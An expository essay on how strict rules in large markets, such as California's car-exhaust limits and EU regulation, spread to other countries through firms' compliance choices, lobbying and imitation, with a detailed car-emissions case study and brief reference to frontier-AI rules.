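# Trading up: how strict rules in large markets raise standards in other countries, and whether frontier-AI rules could do the same

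## What trading up means and where the idea came from

Trading up occurs when a country's standards rise because its firms trade with a stricter market. A company that wants to sell in a large market has to meet that market's rules. Making one version of a product is often cheaper than making two, so customers in countries with no such rule get the stricter version as well. Their governments may later write the rule into their own law.

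The iPhone's charging port is a familiar example. In 2022 the European Union passed a law requiring phones, tablets and headphones to use a common charger, USB-C, to spare consumers frustration and cut electronic waste. iPhones used Apple's own Lightning connector. Greg Joswiak, the company's head of marketing, said that Apple preferred to go its own way but would "have to comply", and in September 2023, more than a year before enforcement was due to begin, Apple released an iPhone with a USB-C port. Fortune (2023) judged that European regulation, rather than Apple's product plans, appeared to be behind the switch. Apple had already moved most of its iPads to USB-C and might eventually have moved the iPhone too, but the law set a deadline. Apple also made the change to iPhones sold in countries where the European law has no force, such as the United States and Japan.

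David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) called the pattern the California effect, after the state whose limits on car exhaust spread to the rest of the United States and beyond. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) named the European Union's version. Their work is newly relevant because the European Union and several American states now regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It matters whether these rules will spread as the exhaust limits did.

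### The fear of a race to the bottom

Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was arguing against the common expectation that free trade would cause a race to the bottom. Critics of free trade held that once capital can move anywhere, governments must compete for it by lowering the cost of doing business. They saw weakening protections for workers and the environment as an easy way to do this, and expected cuts in one country to lead to cuts in others.

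Peter Swire's *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (1996) sets out the traditional logic of a race to laxity with two identical hypothetical states. Both start with pollution rules at seven on a ten-point scale of strictness, the best level for their citizens. One state lowers its standard to draw factories from the other, which then lowers its own to win them back. Both end at four, with dirtier air and the same number of factories as before, and neither gains by raising its standard alone.

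The model for this fear came from American company law. A firm can take its charter from any state and do business in all of them, and Delaware won the competition for charters with rules that suited managers. Scholars call it the Delaware effect when jurisdictions lower their standards to attract business. As trade barriers fell, many people expected countries to do the same.

Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, reviewed the research and found little support for a general race to the bottom in environmental policy, in which governments weaken their rules to attract or keep investment. Strict environmental rules had hardly affected where firms chose to build, partly because the cost of compliance was modest for most of them. Air quality had improved in the large cities of China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States during decades in which capital became more mobile.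 Vogel and Kagan concede, however, that cleaner air does not show how strict the rules would have been without foreign competition. Even when citizens want a standard tightened, a government may decline because it fears, rightly or wrongly, that investors will leave. Researchers call this regulatory chill, and it is much harder to observe than a weakened rule.

Swire also cautions that people use "bottom" to mean both lax rules and bad outcomes, though a lax rule may be the better one and a strict rule may do little except shelter local firms from competition. "Race to the bottom" and "race to the top" are more useful as plain descriptions of jurisdictions repeatedly loosening or tightening their rules in response to one another.

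### Vogel's argument and its limits

*Trading Up* argued that open trade often strengthens health, safety and environmental standards. Vogel's leading example was car exhaust, but he also drew evidence from well-known conflicts over trade and regulation, including the European Community's ban on hormone-treated beef, the American embargo on tuna from fleets whose nets killed dolphins, a Danish law on returnable bottles, and the environmental disputes over the North American Free Trade Agreement.

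When a large, rich market tightens a rule about a product, foreign firms that sell there must redesign the product. Once they have paid for the redesign, a similar rule at home costs them little. It may even help them, since they can build one model for every market while local competitors who never exported still have to pay for the redesign. So when environmental or consumer groups at home demand the stricter rule, the exporters have less reason to resist and may join in. Vogel also described a second route, in which producers inside the strict jurisdiction sometimes favour demanding standards because they can meet them more easily than foreign rivals can. Political scientists call alliances between campaigners and firms that benefit from the same rule "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and illegal liquor sellers who both wanted to keep legal alcohol off the market.

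German carmakers are an example of the first route. California was an important part of their American market and they already built cars to its limits, so they pressed for European limits as close as possible to California's, as Vogel explained to the radio reporters Ma and Woods (2022) in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, point out that public alarm in Germany over acid rain was also already fuelling demand for tighter European rules, and that the carmakers' interests strengthened the government's support for them.

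Vogel accepted that the effect might be largely confined to product standards. A product standard is a rule about the thing sold, such as a limit on a new car's exhaust emissions, and officials can check compliance when the product enters the market. A process standard is a rule about how a thing is made or how a firm is run, such as a limit on the sulphur dioxide that a steel furnace may emit. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist whom Vogel and Kagan quote, observed that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one. A steelmaker therefore has no commercial reason to adopt the furnace rules of the countries it exports to.

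Governments that want to keep out goods because of how they were made also face practical and legal obstacles. Swire imagines California trying to block goods from a polluting factory in Nevada. Californian officials would need to inspect a plant in another state, which might refuse them entry, and American courts look harshly on states that discriminate against goods from elsewhere. Countries face a similar legal barrier. Vogel, writing in The American Prospect, explained that World Trade Organization rules generally stop members from restricting imports because of how they were made, even if child labour was used. He concluded, uncomfortably for a defender of open trade, that a liberal world economy is compatible with generous welfare states but also lets governments go on oppressing workers and damaging the environment.

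Evidence from within Europe fits the distinction well. A study by Jonathan Golub, summarised by Vogel and Kagan, found that the European Union tended to set common product standards near the level of its greener members, notably Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark. Those countries could bar goods that didn't comply from their markets, which gave the other members a reason to agree. The greener members had no similar power over factories abroad, and the common rules on production often did little more than restate what most members already required.

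The distinction between product rules and process rules has exceptions. The European Community's ban on fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps regulated how trappers work, yet it led to stricter policies in Canada and, to a smaller extent, in the United States. Its ban on hormone-treated beef closed a valuable market to American exporters but did not change American rules. Sebastiaan Princen, who compared the two disputes, attributed much of the difference to cost, since the Americans could change their trapping practices fairly cheaply but not the way they raised cattle. The distinction is therefore a strong guide to where trading up will occur, though a large market can sometimes make the right to sell depend on how goods are produced.

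Vogel also did not claim that stricter rules are always better, and Swire reads him as taking no general position on the question. Vogel's account gives producers a prominent role, so it easily allows for rules that raise prices and protect local industry.

### From California to Brussels

By the time Bradford wrote, the United States was no longer the strictest large market. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), an essay for The Regulatory Review, Vogel dated the change to around 1990. In the three decades before that, the United States had usually regulated more cautiously than Europe, on matters from pesticides to new drugs. Afterwards the European Union took the lead with rules on chemicals, hazardous materials in electronics and genetically modified crops. He wrote that many other countries now based their policies on European ones, and that many global firms applied European consumer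 and environmental standards to everything they sold, including in the United States.

Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this influence the Brussels effect and developed a theory to explain it. She defined it as the worldwide spread of European Union rules through market forces, without a treaty or a threat of sanctions. Earlier writers had explained such influence mainly by the size of the market. In *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of her article, Bradford (2014) argued that size is not enough, because China and Japan also have very large markets and do not set the world's rules. She listed five conditions, the first of which is market size.

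She also distinguished two kinds of spread that the earlier literature had tended to treat as one. In de facto spread, firms apply a jurisdiction's rule in places where no law requires it, as Apple did with its charging port. In de jure spread, other governments write a similar rule into their own law. Perkins and Neumayer give a small example of de jure spread from earlier research. Germany, the leading buyer of Indian leather, restricted certain chemicals in leather goods, and the Indian government then banned the import and production of those chemicals.

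The separation matters because Vogel's account leads towards new laws in the exporting country, whereas Bradford thinks such laws often never come. She argues that much of global business follows European rules on competition, privacy and food safety while the United States keeps its own. This is closer to one regulator overriding the others than to a race to the top, and firms comply reluctantly because they would otherwise lose European customers. She also argues that the effect extends beyond a narrow set of environmental product rules to privacy and competition law, which govern how companies behave. If she is right, AI rules have a better chance of spreading this way, because many of them concern a developer's conduct.

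Her 2020 book, also called *The Brussels Effect*, extended the argument through long studies of competition policy, the digital economy, consumer safety and the environment, and brought the term into general use. A Cato Institute review highlights one of the book's better examples of how the first kind of spread can lead to the second. American technology companies at first worried about the cost of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Once they had to comply with it worldwide, they lobbied Congress to use it as a template, partly to put the same burden on competitors that did no business in Europe.

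Vogel and Bradford relied mainly on individual cases, which can show that the effect exists but not how often it occurs. Statistical studies up to 2010 gave mixed results. Perkins and Neumayer attribute this to how those studies measured trade. Most counted a country's total trade, although the theory concerns exports to stricter markets. Their own test, on car-exhaust standards in developing countries, supports Vogel.

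### Market pressure, legal reach and treaties

The term "Brussels effect" has become less precise as it has become more popular. Graham Greenleaf complains in *EU AI Act* that people use it for any route by which European standards reach other countries. He distinguishes between voluntary adoption by companies, copying by legislatures, international agreements, and laws that apply directly to foreign firms.

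That last route is the easiest to mistake for market-driven spread. The GDPR applies to some companies outside the European Union when their actions have effects inside it, and they can be penalized for violations. The European Union's AI Act contains two provisions of the same type. If an American online shop gives its French customers the privacy rights in the GDPR, it is obeying a law that binds it, and nothing has yet improved for anyone outside Europe. It would be de facto spread if the shop also gave those rights to customers in Texas because it preferred to run a single system.

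Bradford distinguishes the Brussels effect from rules that states negotiate and from coercion, in which one jurisdiction imposes its rules on others through threats or sanctions. Patrin (2021), in a review of Bradford's book, notes that the European Union also uses channels other than the market, including agreements with individual countries and its policy towards its neighbours. A country must adopt European law to join the Union, so a European-style statute in a candidate country is poor evidence for the power of markets. The upward movement that Golub found inside the Union was also only partly a market effect, because European legislation completed what market pressure from Germany and its allies had started.

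Negotiation can also produce an international floor, a minimum standard that states have agreed on in a treaty or an international body. In the research that Vogel and Kagan review, Philipp Genschel and Thomas Plümper found that rules on the capital banks must hold against losses were getting laxer until governments cooperated to make them stricter. Cooperation was easier because a few countries could gain from the agreement by themselves, and the benefits of joining grew as others joined. A floor can cover production methods as readily as products, which makes it valuable where market pressure is weak, but it is also harder to get. Genschel and Plümper describe, for example, how the European Community tried and failed to agree on a common tax on interest payments.

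These routes differ in how much they protect people outside the strict market, and for how long. A company that follows a foreign rule by choice can stop when making separate versions becomes cheaper, without any parliament voting on it. A domestic law is harder to undo and binds local firms that never export. An international minimum standard commits governments to one another, though they still have to enforce it.

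Three questions therefore apply to any strict rule, whether it concerns car exhaust or AI models. Did firms change what they do in other countries? Did other governments copy the rule? Did an agreed international minimum rise? One of these changes can happen without the others. According to Bradford, American companies follow European competition and privacy rules across much of their business, while American law on both subjects remains different from European law.

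## How a strict market can raise standards elsewhere

A company that sells abroad has three options when one of its markets adopts a strict rule. It can apply the rule to everything it makes, make a compliant version for the strict market and keep the old version for everyone else, or stop selling in the strict market. Customers in other countries get the stricter product only if the company takes the first option, so the explanation of trading up begins with the costs of each.

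### The firm's choice

A hypothetical firm sells 2 million units a year in the strict market and 3 million elsewhere, and earns $150 on each. Running a second version of its product would cost $150 million a year. The rule adds a compliance cost to every unit that meets it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the firm absorbs this cost and sells as many units as before.

If the firm complies everywhere, it pays the compliance cost on all 5 million units. If it makes two versions, it pays that cost on only 2 million units, plus the $150 million for the second version. If it leaves, it gives up $300 million in earnings, however expensive the rule is.

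| Compliance cost per unit | Comply everywhere | Make two versions | Leave the strict market | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $200 million | $230 million | $300 million | Comply everywhere |
| $60 | $300 million | $270 million | $300 million | Make two versions |
| $90 | $450 million | $330 million | $300 million | Leave |

A more demanding rule can therefore protect fewer people. If compliance costs $40 a unit, all 5 million buyers get the stricter product. At $60, only the 2 million buyers in the strict market get it. At $90, the firm sells the stricter product to nobody, and its former customers must find another supplier or go without. A government that hopes its rule will spread has a reason to keep compliance costs low.

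The same calculation gives the general conditions. Let S be the number of units sold in the strict market, E the number sold elsewhere, m the earnings per unit, c the compliance cost per unit and D the cost of running a second version.

- Complying everywhere is cheaper than making two versions if c × E < D.
- Complying everywhere is cheaper than leaving if c × (S + E) < m × S.
- Making two versions is cheaper than leaving if c × S + D < m × S.

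The firm complies everywhere when the first two inequalities hold. In the example, it switches from one version to two at $50 a unit and leaves the strict market at $75. The size of the strict market, S, does not appear in the first inequality. A large strict market keeps the firm from leaving, but large sales elsewhere give it more to save by making two versions. If it sold 6 million units elsewhere instead of 3 million, it would start making two versions at $25 a unit. If sales stayed at 3 million but D, the cost of the second version, rose above $180 million, the firm would never make two versions. It would comply everywhere up to $60 a unit and leave the strict market above that.

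In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) use a fuller version of this comparison to judge whether European AI rules will spread. They separate costs that recur with every unit from costs that a firm pays once, such as a redesign. One-off costs may drive a firm out of the strict market, but a firm that stays pays them whether it sells one version or two, so it can't avoid them by making a second version for other markets. A rule whose costs are mostly one-off is therefore more likely to spread. They also consider how customers elsewhere respond. If the compliant product works less well, lost sales make complying everywhere more expensive. If buyers take compliance as a sign of quality, extra sales may cover part of the cost.

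### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for global business only if five conditions are met: a large market, regulatory capacity, a preference for strict rules, inelastic targets and non-divisibility.

How much a firm would lose by leaving a large market depends on how much it sells there. Bradford gives the example of a European directive on recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals in scrapped cars. Japanese and Korean manufacturers with strong European sales adapted to it, but it had little effect on American carmakers, which exported almost no cars to Europe. For rules to spread, the industry must also contain firms that sell in several regions. Siegmann and Anderljung contrast European rules on chemicals, which spread through a global industry, with rules on metals, which did not because most metal producers sell only within their own region.

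Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish or exclude firms that break them. If a regulator lacks it, firms can ignore the rule and spend nothing on compliance, even inside the strict market. Bradford thought in 2014 that the fast-growing Asian economies would need time to build such institutions. Capacity also varies by subject. The European Union has strong powers over trade and competition, but its member states have kept control of corporate taxation, so firms have no common European tax rate to apply abroad.

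The jurisdiction must also want strict rules. A product that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too, so only the strictest standard can displace the others. The United States has long had the market and the agencies to set global rules, but it can overtake a strict European rule only by adopting a stricter one, which it may not think worthwhile. Sometimes two jurisdictions are strict about different features of the same product. A firm that sells one version in both must then meet both sets of requirements, which together are stricter than either government's own.

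A strict rule will not spread if the people or firms it covers can move out of its reach. Bradford calls targets that cannot easily move "inelastic". European consumers will not emigrate because of a food safety rule, so a food company has to meet the rule or lose them. Capital moves more easily, so if the European Union taxed financial transactions, traders could take their business to another financial centre. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American corporate governance law passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, set what many considered the strictest standard in the world. Years later, scholars still disagreed about whether it had raised standards elsewhere or had led foreign companies to list their shares outside the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung extend the condition to customers who stay but switch to a substitute because a rule makes a product more expensive or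 worse. This shrinks the strict market and makes it easier for firms to abandon.

When these four conditions hold, firms obey the rule in the strict market. Whether they also apply it elsewhere depends on the fifth condition, non-divisibility, which corresponds to a high D in the inequalities. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, says that this condition provides most of her theory's explanatory power.

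Non-divisibility often results from cost, because long production runs are cheaper than short ones. The same can apply to factories. *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* (Radaelli, 2004) cites evidence that German and American corporations use the same environmental standards in their plants in developing countries as at home. In other cases the law makes division impossible. In 2001 the European Union blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the American authorities had cleared it. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the European decision ended the deal everywhere.

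Genetically modified crops are hard to keep separate from unmodified ones. An American farmer who grew modified crops for the home market and unmodified ones for Europe would have to stop pollen drifting between fields, and everyone down the chain would need separate equipment, stores and shipping containers, and a way to trace each batch to the consumer. Some farmers therefore grow only varieties that the European Union has approved, wherever they sell them. A company may also choose to sell a single version of a product to protect its reputation, since customers elsewhere may resent learning that Europeans get better protection.

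When companies can cheaply treat markets differently, they follow a strict market's rules only in that market. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs so they could vary content and prices by region. An employer that pays the legal minimum wage in France saves nothing by paying the same wage in Vietnam. China meets several of the other conditions, but Siegmann and Anderljung doubt that foreign firms will follow its digital rules abroad, because many of them already make a separate product for the Chinese market.

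New technology can also make products more divisible. The Cato Institute review of Bradford's book points out that websites can block content for European visitors alone, and that 3D printing makes it easier to tailor goods to local rules. Bradford accepts that firms have an incentive to develop such techniques. Judgments about divisibility can also be circular, because outsiders rarely know what a second version would cost. If they conclude that a product is indivisible merely because the firm sold one version, indivisibility can't explain why the firm did so. Better evidence is available before the rule takes effect, such as whether the firm already sells different versions in different regions, or whether compliance requires changes early in the product's design.

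### Baptists and bootleggers

Whether companies push other governments to adopt the strict market's rule depends on how they responded to it themselves. Suppose every other country is now considering the rule. If compliance costs $40 a unit, the firm in the example already complies everywhere, so the new laws would cost it nothing, while local rivals that never exported would have to start paying to comply. At $60, the firm makes two versions, and the new laws would raise its costs from $270 million to $300 million. At $90, it has left the strict market, and the new laws would cut its profits by $150 million, even if it then returned to that market. Exporters that already comply everywhere are therefore the most likely to lobby for a similar law at home. Firms that make two versions have less reason to want one, unless it would hurt their rivals more.

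Campaigners who want the rule for its own sake often join the exporters. Such alliances are called "Baptists and bootleggers", after Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, an economist, reviewed proposed regulations for the American government in the 1970s and expected to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew it, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that regulation can protect a firm from competition while the public sees only its stated purpose. Regulators go along with such rules when the rules are easy to administer. Yandle found an early case in Magna Carta, which required all cloth woven in England to have the dimensions that London's weavers used.

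When exporters and campaigners work together for a law, the campaigners offer a public reason for it and the firms can testify that compliance is affordable. But the firms want a law that matches what they already do, so the alliance may break up if campaigners ask for more.

The evidence for this step is much better for American rules than for European ones. Siegmann and Anderljung describe it as common for federal and Californian regulation, but in 2022 they knew of only one European rule where researchers had demonstrated it, a scheme for auditing companies' environmental management. So a foreign law's resemblance to a European one is weak evidence that exporters lobbied for it.

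### Other reasons for similar laws

Governments may adopt similar laws without pressure from exporters. A government may simply imitate, copying a rule before anyone knows whether it works. Bradford, in her 2021 interview, explains that European rules are convenient to copy because they are detailed, they exist in many languages, and the European Union offers technical help to governments that adopt them. A country with a small civil service can use the work of a larger one. Learning is more demanding, because the government waits for results and adopts the rule if they are good.

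Shared public demand can produce similar rules without one country copying another. As countries grow richer or face the same kind of pollution, their voters may ask for similar protection at about the same time, and the strict market may just have acted first. Governments may also accept a rule as part of a trade agreement to get what the other side offers in return.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 1985, which made producers responsible for harm from defective goods, shows why copied laws need a separate explanation. Siegmann and Anderljung report that more than a dozen countries adopted similar laws. They found no evidence on whether the directive had changed companies' conduct outside Europe, and it had led to few court cases even inside Europe. Imitation seems to explain these laws better than lobbying by exporters who had already paid to comply.

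The explanations predict different patterns, which researchers can look for in the timing of laws, their wording and the record of who supported them.

| Explanation | Which countries adopt the rule, and when | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Market pressure | Those whose firms export most to the strict market, after the firms have changed their products | Exporters lobby for the law, and rules on traded products spread furthest |
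| Imitation | Those with a similar language or legal tradition, whatever their trade, often before results are known | Copied wording, including parts that fit local conditions badly |
| Learning | Those whose officials are in regular contact with the first country, after results are known | Officials cite the results and leave out what failed |
| Shared public demand | Those with similar incomes or problems, at about the same time | Local campaigns that began before the foreign law, and different wording |
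| Trade agreements | Those that sign, around the date of the agreement | The agreement itself requires the rule |

Several of these mechanisms can operate in one country. For example, exporters may persuade a government to act, and its officials may then copy a foreign law. The order of events is especially useful for telling the mechanisms apart. If firms changed their products only after their own government passed a law, exporters who had already complied cannot have caused that law.

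Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, tested several explanations for why countries' environmental policies become more alike. They followed 40 policies in 24 industrialised countries from 1970 to 2000. They scored the similarity of each pair of countries by whether both had a policy, whether they used the same instrument and how close their limits were. Average similarity rose from 4 to 56 per cent of the maximum, and the policies became much stricter.

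Binding international rules explained much of the change. Countries converged more if both belonged to the European Union or joined the same international agreements. They also converged more if they belonged to the same international bodies, where officials exchange information, even when no binding rule followed. The amount of trade between two countries had no clear effect, even for policies on traded products and production methods. The strength of green parties also had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for international influences. Countries with similar incomes and cultures converged somewhat more.

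For example, by 2000, 23 of the 24 countries limited the heavy metals that factories discharge into rivers and lakes, although no treaty or European law required it. These limits are process standards, which market pressure should seldom spread. Case studies attributed much of the change to officials learning from one another, as when Hungary copied Germany's limits.

These results count against the idea that market pressure explains most cases of countries adopting similar environmental laws, but they do not refute Vogel or Bradford. Holzinger and colleagues studied laws, so their data cannot show whether companies had already changed their products. They also measured total trade, not exports to the stricter country, a weakness Perkins and Neumayer found in other studies. They themselves suggest that governments may have agreed on common rules because they feared competition from laxer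 countries. In that case, a change that trade had helped to cause would appear in the statistics as the effect of a treaty.

### Agreement among the great powers

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the United States and the European Union write the world's rules because their markets are so large. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he calls agreement among the great powers necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. Judged by market size, China would now have to be part of that agreement.

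In his account, whether the great powers agree depends on what it would cost each of them to change its existing rules. These costs are highest where the people affected cannot easily move to other work. Farmers, for example, have more reason to fight a new rule than to change occupation. Trade makes a common rule more valuable but does little to reduce this resistance.

Drezner tested the argument on four subjects, including finance and genetically modified crops. After the financial crises of the 1990s, both the United States and the European Union wanted stricter standards for banks and markets. Developing countries faced high costs in meeting them, so the two powers worked through a small body, the Financial Stability Forum, where those countries could not block agreement. The two powers disagreed about modified crops, and neither would give way. Each promoted its own rules in friendly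 international bodies, and other countries split between the two sides.

Bradford argues that great powers can disagree without producing rival standards. If her five conditions hold, she says, companies follow the stricter rule whatever the other government thinks. Genetically modified crops give some support to both Bradford and Drezner. Governments remained divided, as Drezner's theory predicts, but some American farmers grew only what Europe had approved. Drezner mainly explains what governments agree on, while Bradford mainly explains what companies do. Their predictions conflict directly only where a firm could follow either standard, and there the outcome should depend on the cost of making a second version of the product.

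Drezner's argument is most useful for explaining when international minimum standards rise. A strict market can change products without the consent of other large markets, but it cannot commit them to a treaty. He also doubts that an agreement will last if the great powers dislike it. In 2001 campaigners helped to win a declaration at the World Trade Organization that gave poorer countries more freedom to override drug patents to protect public health. The United States then signed a series of bilateral trade agreements with stricter patent rules that took back some of this freedom.

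## Car exhaust rules: California, the other American states and the world

Strict limits on car exhaust are Vogel's leading example of trading up, and they have spread to dozens of countries without a worldwide treaty. Researchers have since tested his account with data from more than a hundred countries. California could take the lead only because federal law allowed it, unlike any other state, to set its own limits.

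### The waiver

California regulated cars before the federal government did. Its legislature called for statewide emission standards in 1959, and Congress passed its first law on the subject in 1965. Carmakers feared having to meet 51 different sets of limits, one federal and one for each state. In 1967 Congress barred the states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law preemption.

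Congress made an exception to the ban for California, which had severe smog and long experience of regulating cars. The state writes its own standards, determines that as a whole they protect the public at least as well as the federal ones, and asks for a waiver. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, must grant it unless opponents show that one of three limited grounds for refusal applies. The EPA has granted more than 75 waivers, according to the State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the state filed in a lawsuit over the waivers.

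In 1977 Congress added Section 177 to the Clean Air Act, which lets other states adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly. A carmaker therefore never faces more than two sets of limits. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that states can adopt only those standards for which California has received a waiver.

Seventeen states have used the option, according to Mindock (2026), *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*. They were slow to adopt the standards, which New York applied from model year 1993, Massachusetts from 1995, Vermont from 2000, and Maine and Pennsylvania from 2001, according to *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards* (2022), a table by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. In the same table, California accounts for 11.0 per cent of new car and light truck sales in the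 United States, and California and those five states together account for 23.8 per cent. Later adopters have raised the share further. Some states copied only part of the programme. Pennsylvania, for example, adopted the exhaust limits but not the requirement to sell zero-emission vehicles.

Each time another state adopts California's rules, carmakers have less reason to build a second version. Since 1967 they have been free to sell a "federal car" outside California, so buyers elsewhere did not automatically get the car built to California's stricter rules. For a carmaker whose sales match the national pattern, a separate federal car saves the cost of California's rules on 89 of every 100 cars if California acts alone, but on only 76 once the five early adopters join. Running a second version costs as much as before, so the savings are less likely to cover it.

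### From California to federal and European law

The federal government has repeatedly applied California's rules to the whole country. In 1988 California became the first to make carmakers install equipment that monitors a car's emission controls, and two years later Congress required it nationwide. Federal limits that took effect in stages from model year 1994 followed standards California had adopted in 1989. *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, adds that federal standards under President Obama largely mirrored California's greenhouse gas limits for cars.

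This looks more like learning than market pressure. Federal officials could see how carmakers coped with a rule in one large state before imposing it on the rest of the country. A federal appeals court has called California "a kind of laboratory" for this reason. But the examples from 1988 and 1989 come from California's lawsuit, so they don't show how often the federal government declined to follow the state.

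American law then influenced foreign law. In 1970 the United States became the first country to put strict controls on car emissions (Vogel 2013, *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*). That year's Clean Air Act called for a 90 per cent cut in exhaust emissions from new cars, though the full limits did not apply until 1983. Foreign carmakers that sold in America had to prepare for these limits. Japan, a major exporter, soon tightened its own rules, which took effect in 1978, five years before the full American limits.

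In Vogel's account, German carmakers that already met California's limits then helped to get the standards adopted into European law. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, describes an earlier attempt that failed. Germany and the United Kingdom, Europe's two large car exporters, proposed the American limits to the United Nations commission that set Europe's emission standards at the time. France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the proposal, and Europe settled on more moderate limits.

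In the 1980s Germany successfully pressed the European Commission for stricter common limits. Perkins and Neumayer point out that these limits gave German carmakers an advantage over some of their European rivals, at least for a while. The European Community's Euro 1 standard came into force in 1992. Like the American and Japanese limits, it in effect required catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust gases.

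All three governments took positions that matched their carmakers' exports, as Vogel's theory predicts. But France's veto shows that exporters can want a stricter rule for years without getting it. California's own contribution is also uncertain. After 1970 German carmakers were preparing for strict limits across the whole American market, and Saikawa attributes the pressure on foreign governments to the federal law.

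### Three statistical tests

The German case can't show whether exports usually have this effect. Perkins and Neumayer looked for it in up to 147 developing countries. They graded each country's limits for new petrol cars in 2008 on a scale from 0 (no limits, or weaker than Euro 1) to 4 (equal to Euro 4). They added up each country's exports of cars and car parts, giving more weight to sales in countries with stricter limits. They also measured how much foreign companies had invested in its car industry. They averaged both measures over 2003 to 2007, so that they came before the 2008 limits.

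The study's main estimates cover the 112 countries for which income and the number of cars on the road could also be taken into account. They compare countries one standard deviation apart, a common measure of a typical difference. A difference of this size on the export measure went with 90.2 per cent higher odds of having limits one step stricter, and on foreign investment with 44.7 per cent higher odds. If one country had an even chance of having the stricter limits, an otherwise similar country one standard deviation higher on the export measure would have a chance of about 66 per cent. For foreign investment, the chance would be about 59 per cent.

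The investment result is weaker than the export result. It lost statistical significance when Perkins and Neumayer also allowed for each country's general openness to trade and investment, and it was absent from a second test, which looked only at changes within each country from 1993 to 2008. They advise against reading much into that absence, because they had to fill many gaps in the investment data with zeros. The export result held in both tests.

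They also explain why an exporter would want a law at home when it could already sell its cleaner car there. Advanced engines need better fuel, which refiners seldom supply until a government requires it. A Euro 3 car also costs more to build than a Euro 1 car, so an exporter that sold only the cleaner car at home could lose customers to cheaper rivals. A law solves both problems by requiring the better fuel and holding rivals to the same standard.

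De facto spread was only partial for the same reasons. Large carmakers often designed one basic engine to meet the strictest limits in a group of countries, then used it in all of them. But they usually fitted catalytic converters to suit each country's rules, because the more effective ones cost much more. Some carmakers, including Ford, set their own minimum standards for countries with weak limits or none. Buyers in those countries got cars that were somewhat cleaner than the law required, but not as clean as those sold in California or Germany.

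Saikawa examined when countries first adopted comprehensive limits, meaning limits at least as strict as Euro 1 or the early American and Japanese equivalents. Her data cover 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. In a typical year, about 1 per cent of countries without such limits adopted them. Countries were more likely to do so if a larger share of their car exports went to places that already had them. By her estimate, a country that sent half its car exports to such places had about 56 per cent higher odds of adopting limits in a given year than one that sent a quarter. The relationship also held among developing countries alone.

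Her measure of exports has an advantage over Perkins and Neumayer's because it depends only on where the exports go. Theirs rises with the total value of a country's car exports, so a high score may partly reflect a large car industry. The two measures produce similar results, which makes the finding more credible.

Saikawa also found signs of pressure from competitors. Countries whose carmakers sold in few foreign markets, and had a small share of each, were more likely to adopt limits. She suggests that these firms fitted catalytic converters to show foreign buyers that they could build good cars, and then wanted a law that bound their rivals at home. The statistical evidence for this among developing countries is fairly weak, but her interviews in China support part of it. Firms that had the technology lobbied the Chinese government to adopt the European limits, which it did in 2000 despite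 strong opposition from domestic firms. Besides responding to lobbying, the government wanted cleaner air and a stronger car industry.

Countries that belonged to more international environmental organisations were also more likely to adopt limits, which fits the evidence from Holzinger and colleagues that officials learn from one another in such bodies. Cause and effect may also run in both directions between exports and limits. Saikawa found that car exports were roughly twice as large when both the exporting and the importing country had limits as when only the exporter did. A government that expects such a gain may adopt limits to win new export markets, before its carmakers depend on those markets.

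Among the American states, by contrast, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) found that California had at best a minor influence. Their paper, *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the costs of reducing pollution in each state from 1977 to 1994 and tested whether states use one another's costs as a benchmark for their own. California's immediate neighbours did not appear to follow it.

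The three studies are compatible because they measured different things. The usual data on these costs come from a survey of what manufacturers spend to control pollution at their plants, so they mostly reflect process standards, which govern how goods are made. Exporters have little commercial reason to want such rules at home. The other two studies examined limits that carmakers must meet to sell in a strict market.

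Fredriksson and Millimet's data also end just after New York, the first state to adopt California's car standards, began applying them with model year 1993, so even the car rules had barely begun to spread between states. Their study is good evidence that California did not lead the other states on pollution in general, but weak evidence about cars. Its result is close to what Vogel would expect for process standards.

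### Whose standards the world copied

Most countries that set strict limits copied Europe's. Perkins and Neumayer report that the vast majority of developing countries with such limits, including China and South Africa, based them on the Euro standards. Chile mainly followed the United States, and Canada and Taiwan also drew on American or Japanese standards. Saikawa reports that 67 countries had comprehensive limits by 2009, 36 of them developing countries.

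California therefore influenced most of the world indirectly. It helped shape American rules, which gave German carmakers a reason to seek stricter European rules. Other governments then copied the European rules, and few of them worked from California's own standards.

Many countries copied Europe's limits rather than America's, though Europe's were not stricter for every pollutant. Perkins and Neumayer note that American standards were tighter on nitrogen oxides, while recent European ones were tighter on carbon monoxide. The convenience of European rules, which Bradford stresses, may have mattered more than their strictness. Many of the countries that copied them also stayed some stages behind Europe. In 2008, when the European Union was about to introduce Euro 5, no developing country in the sample had gone beyond Euro 4, and some had no national limits.

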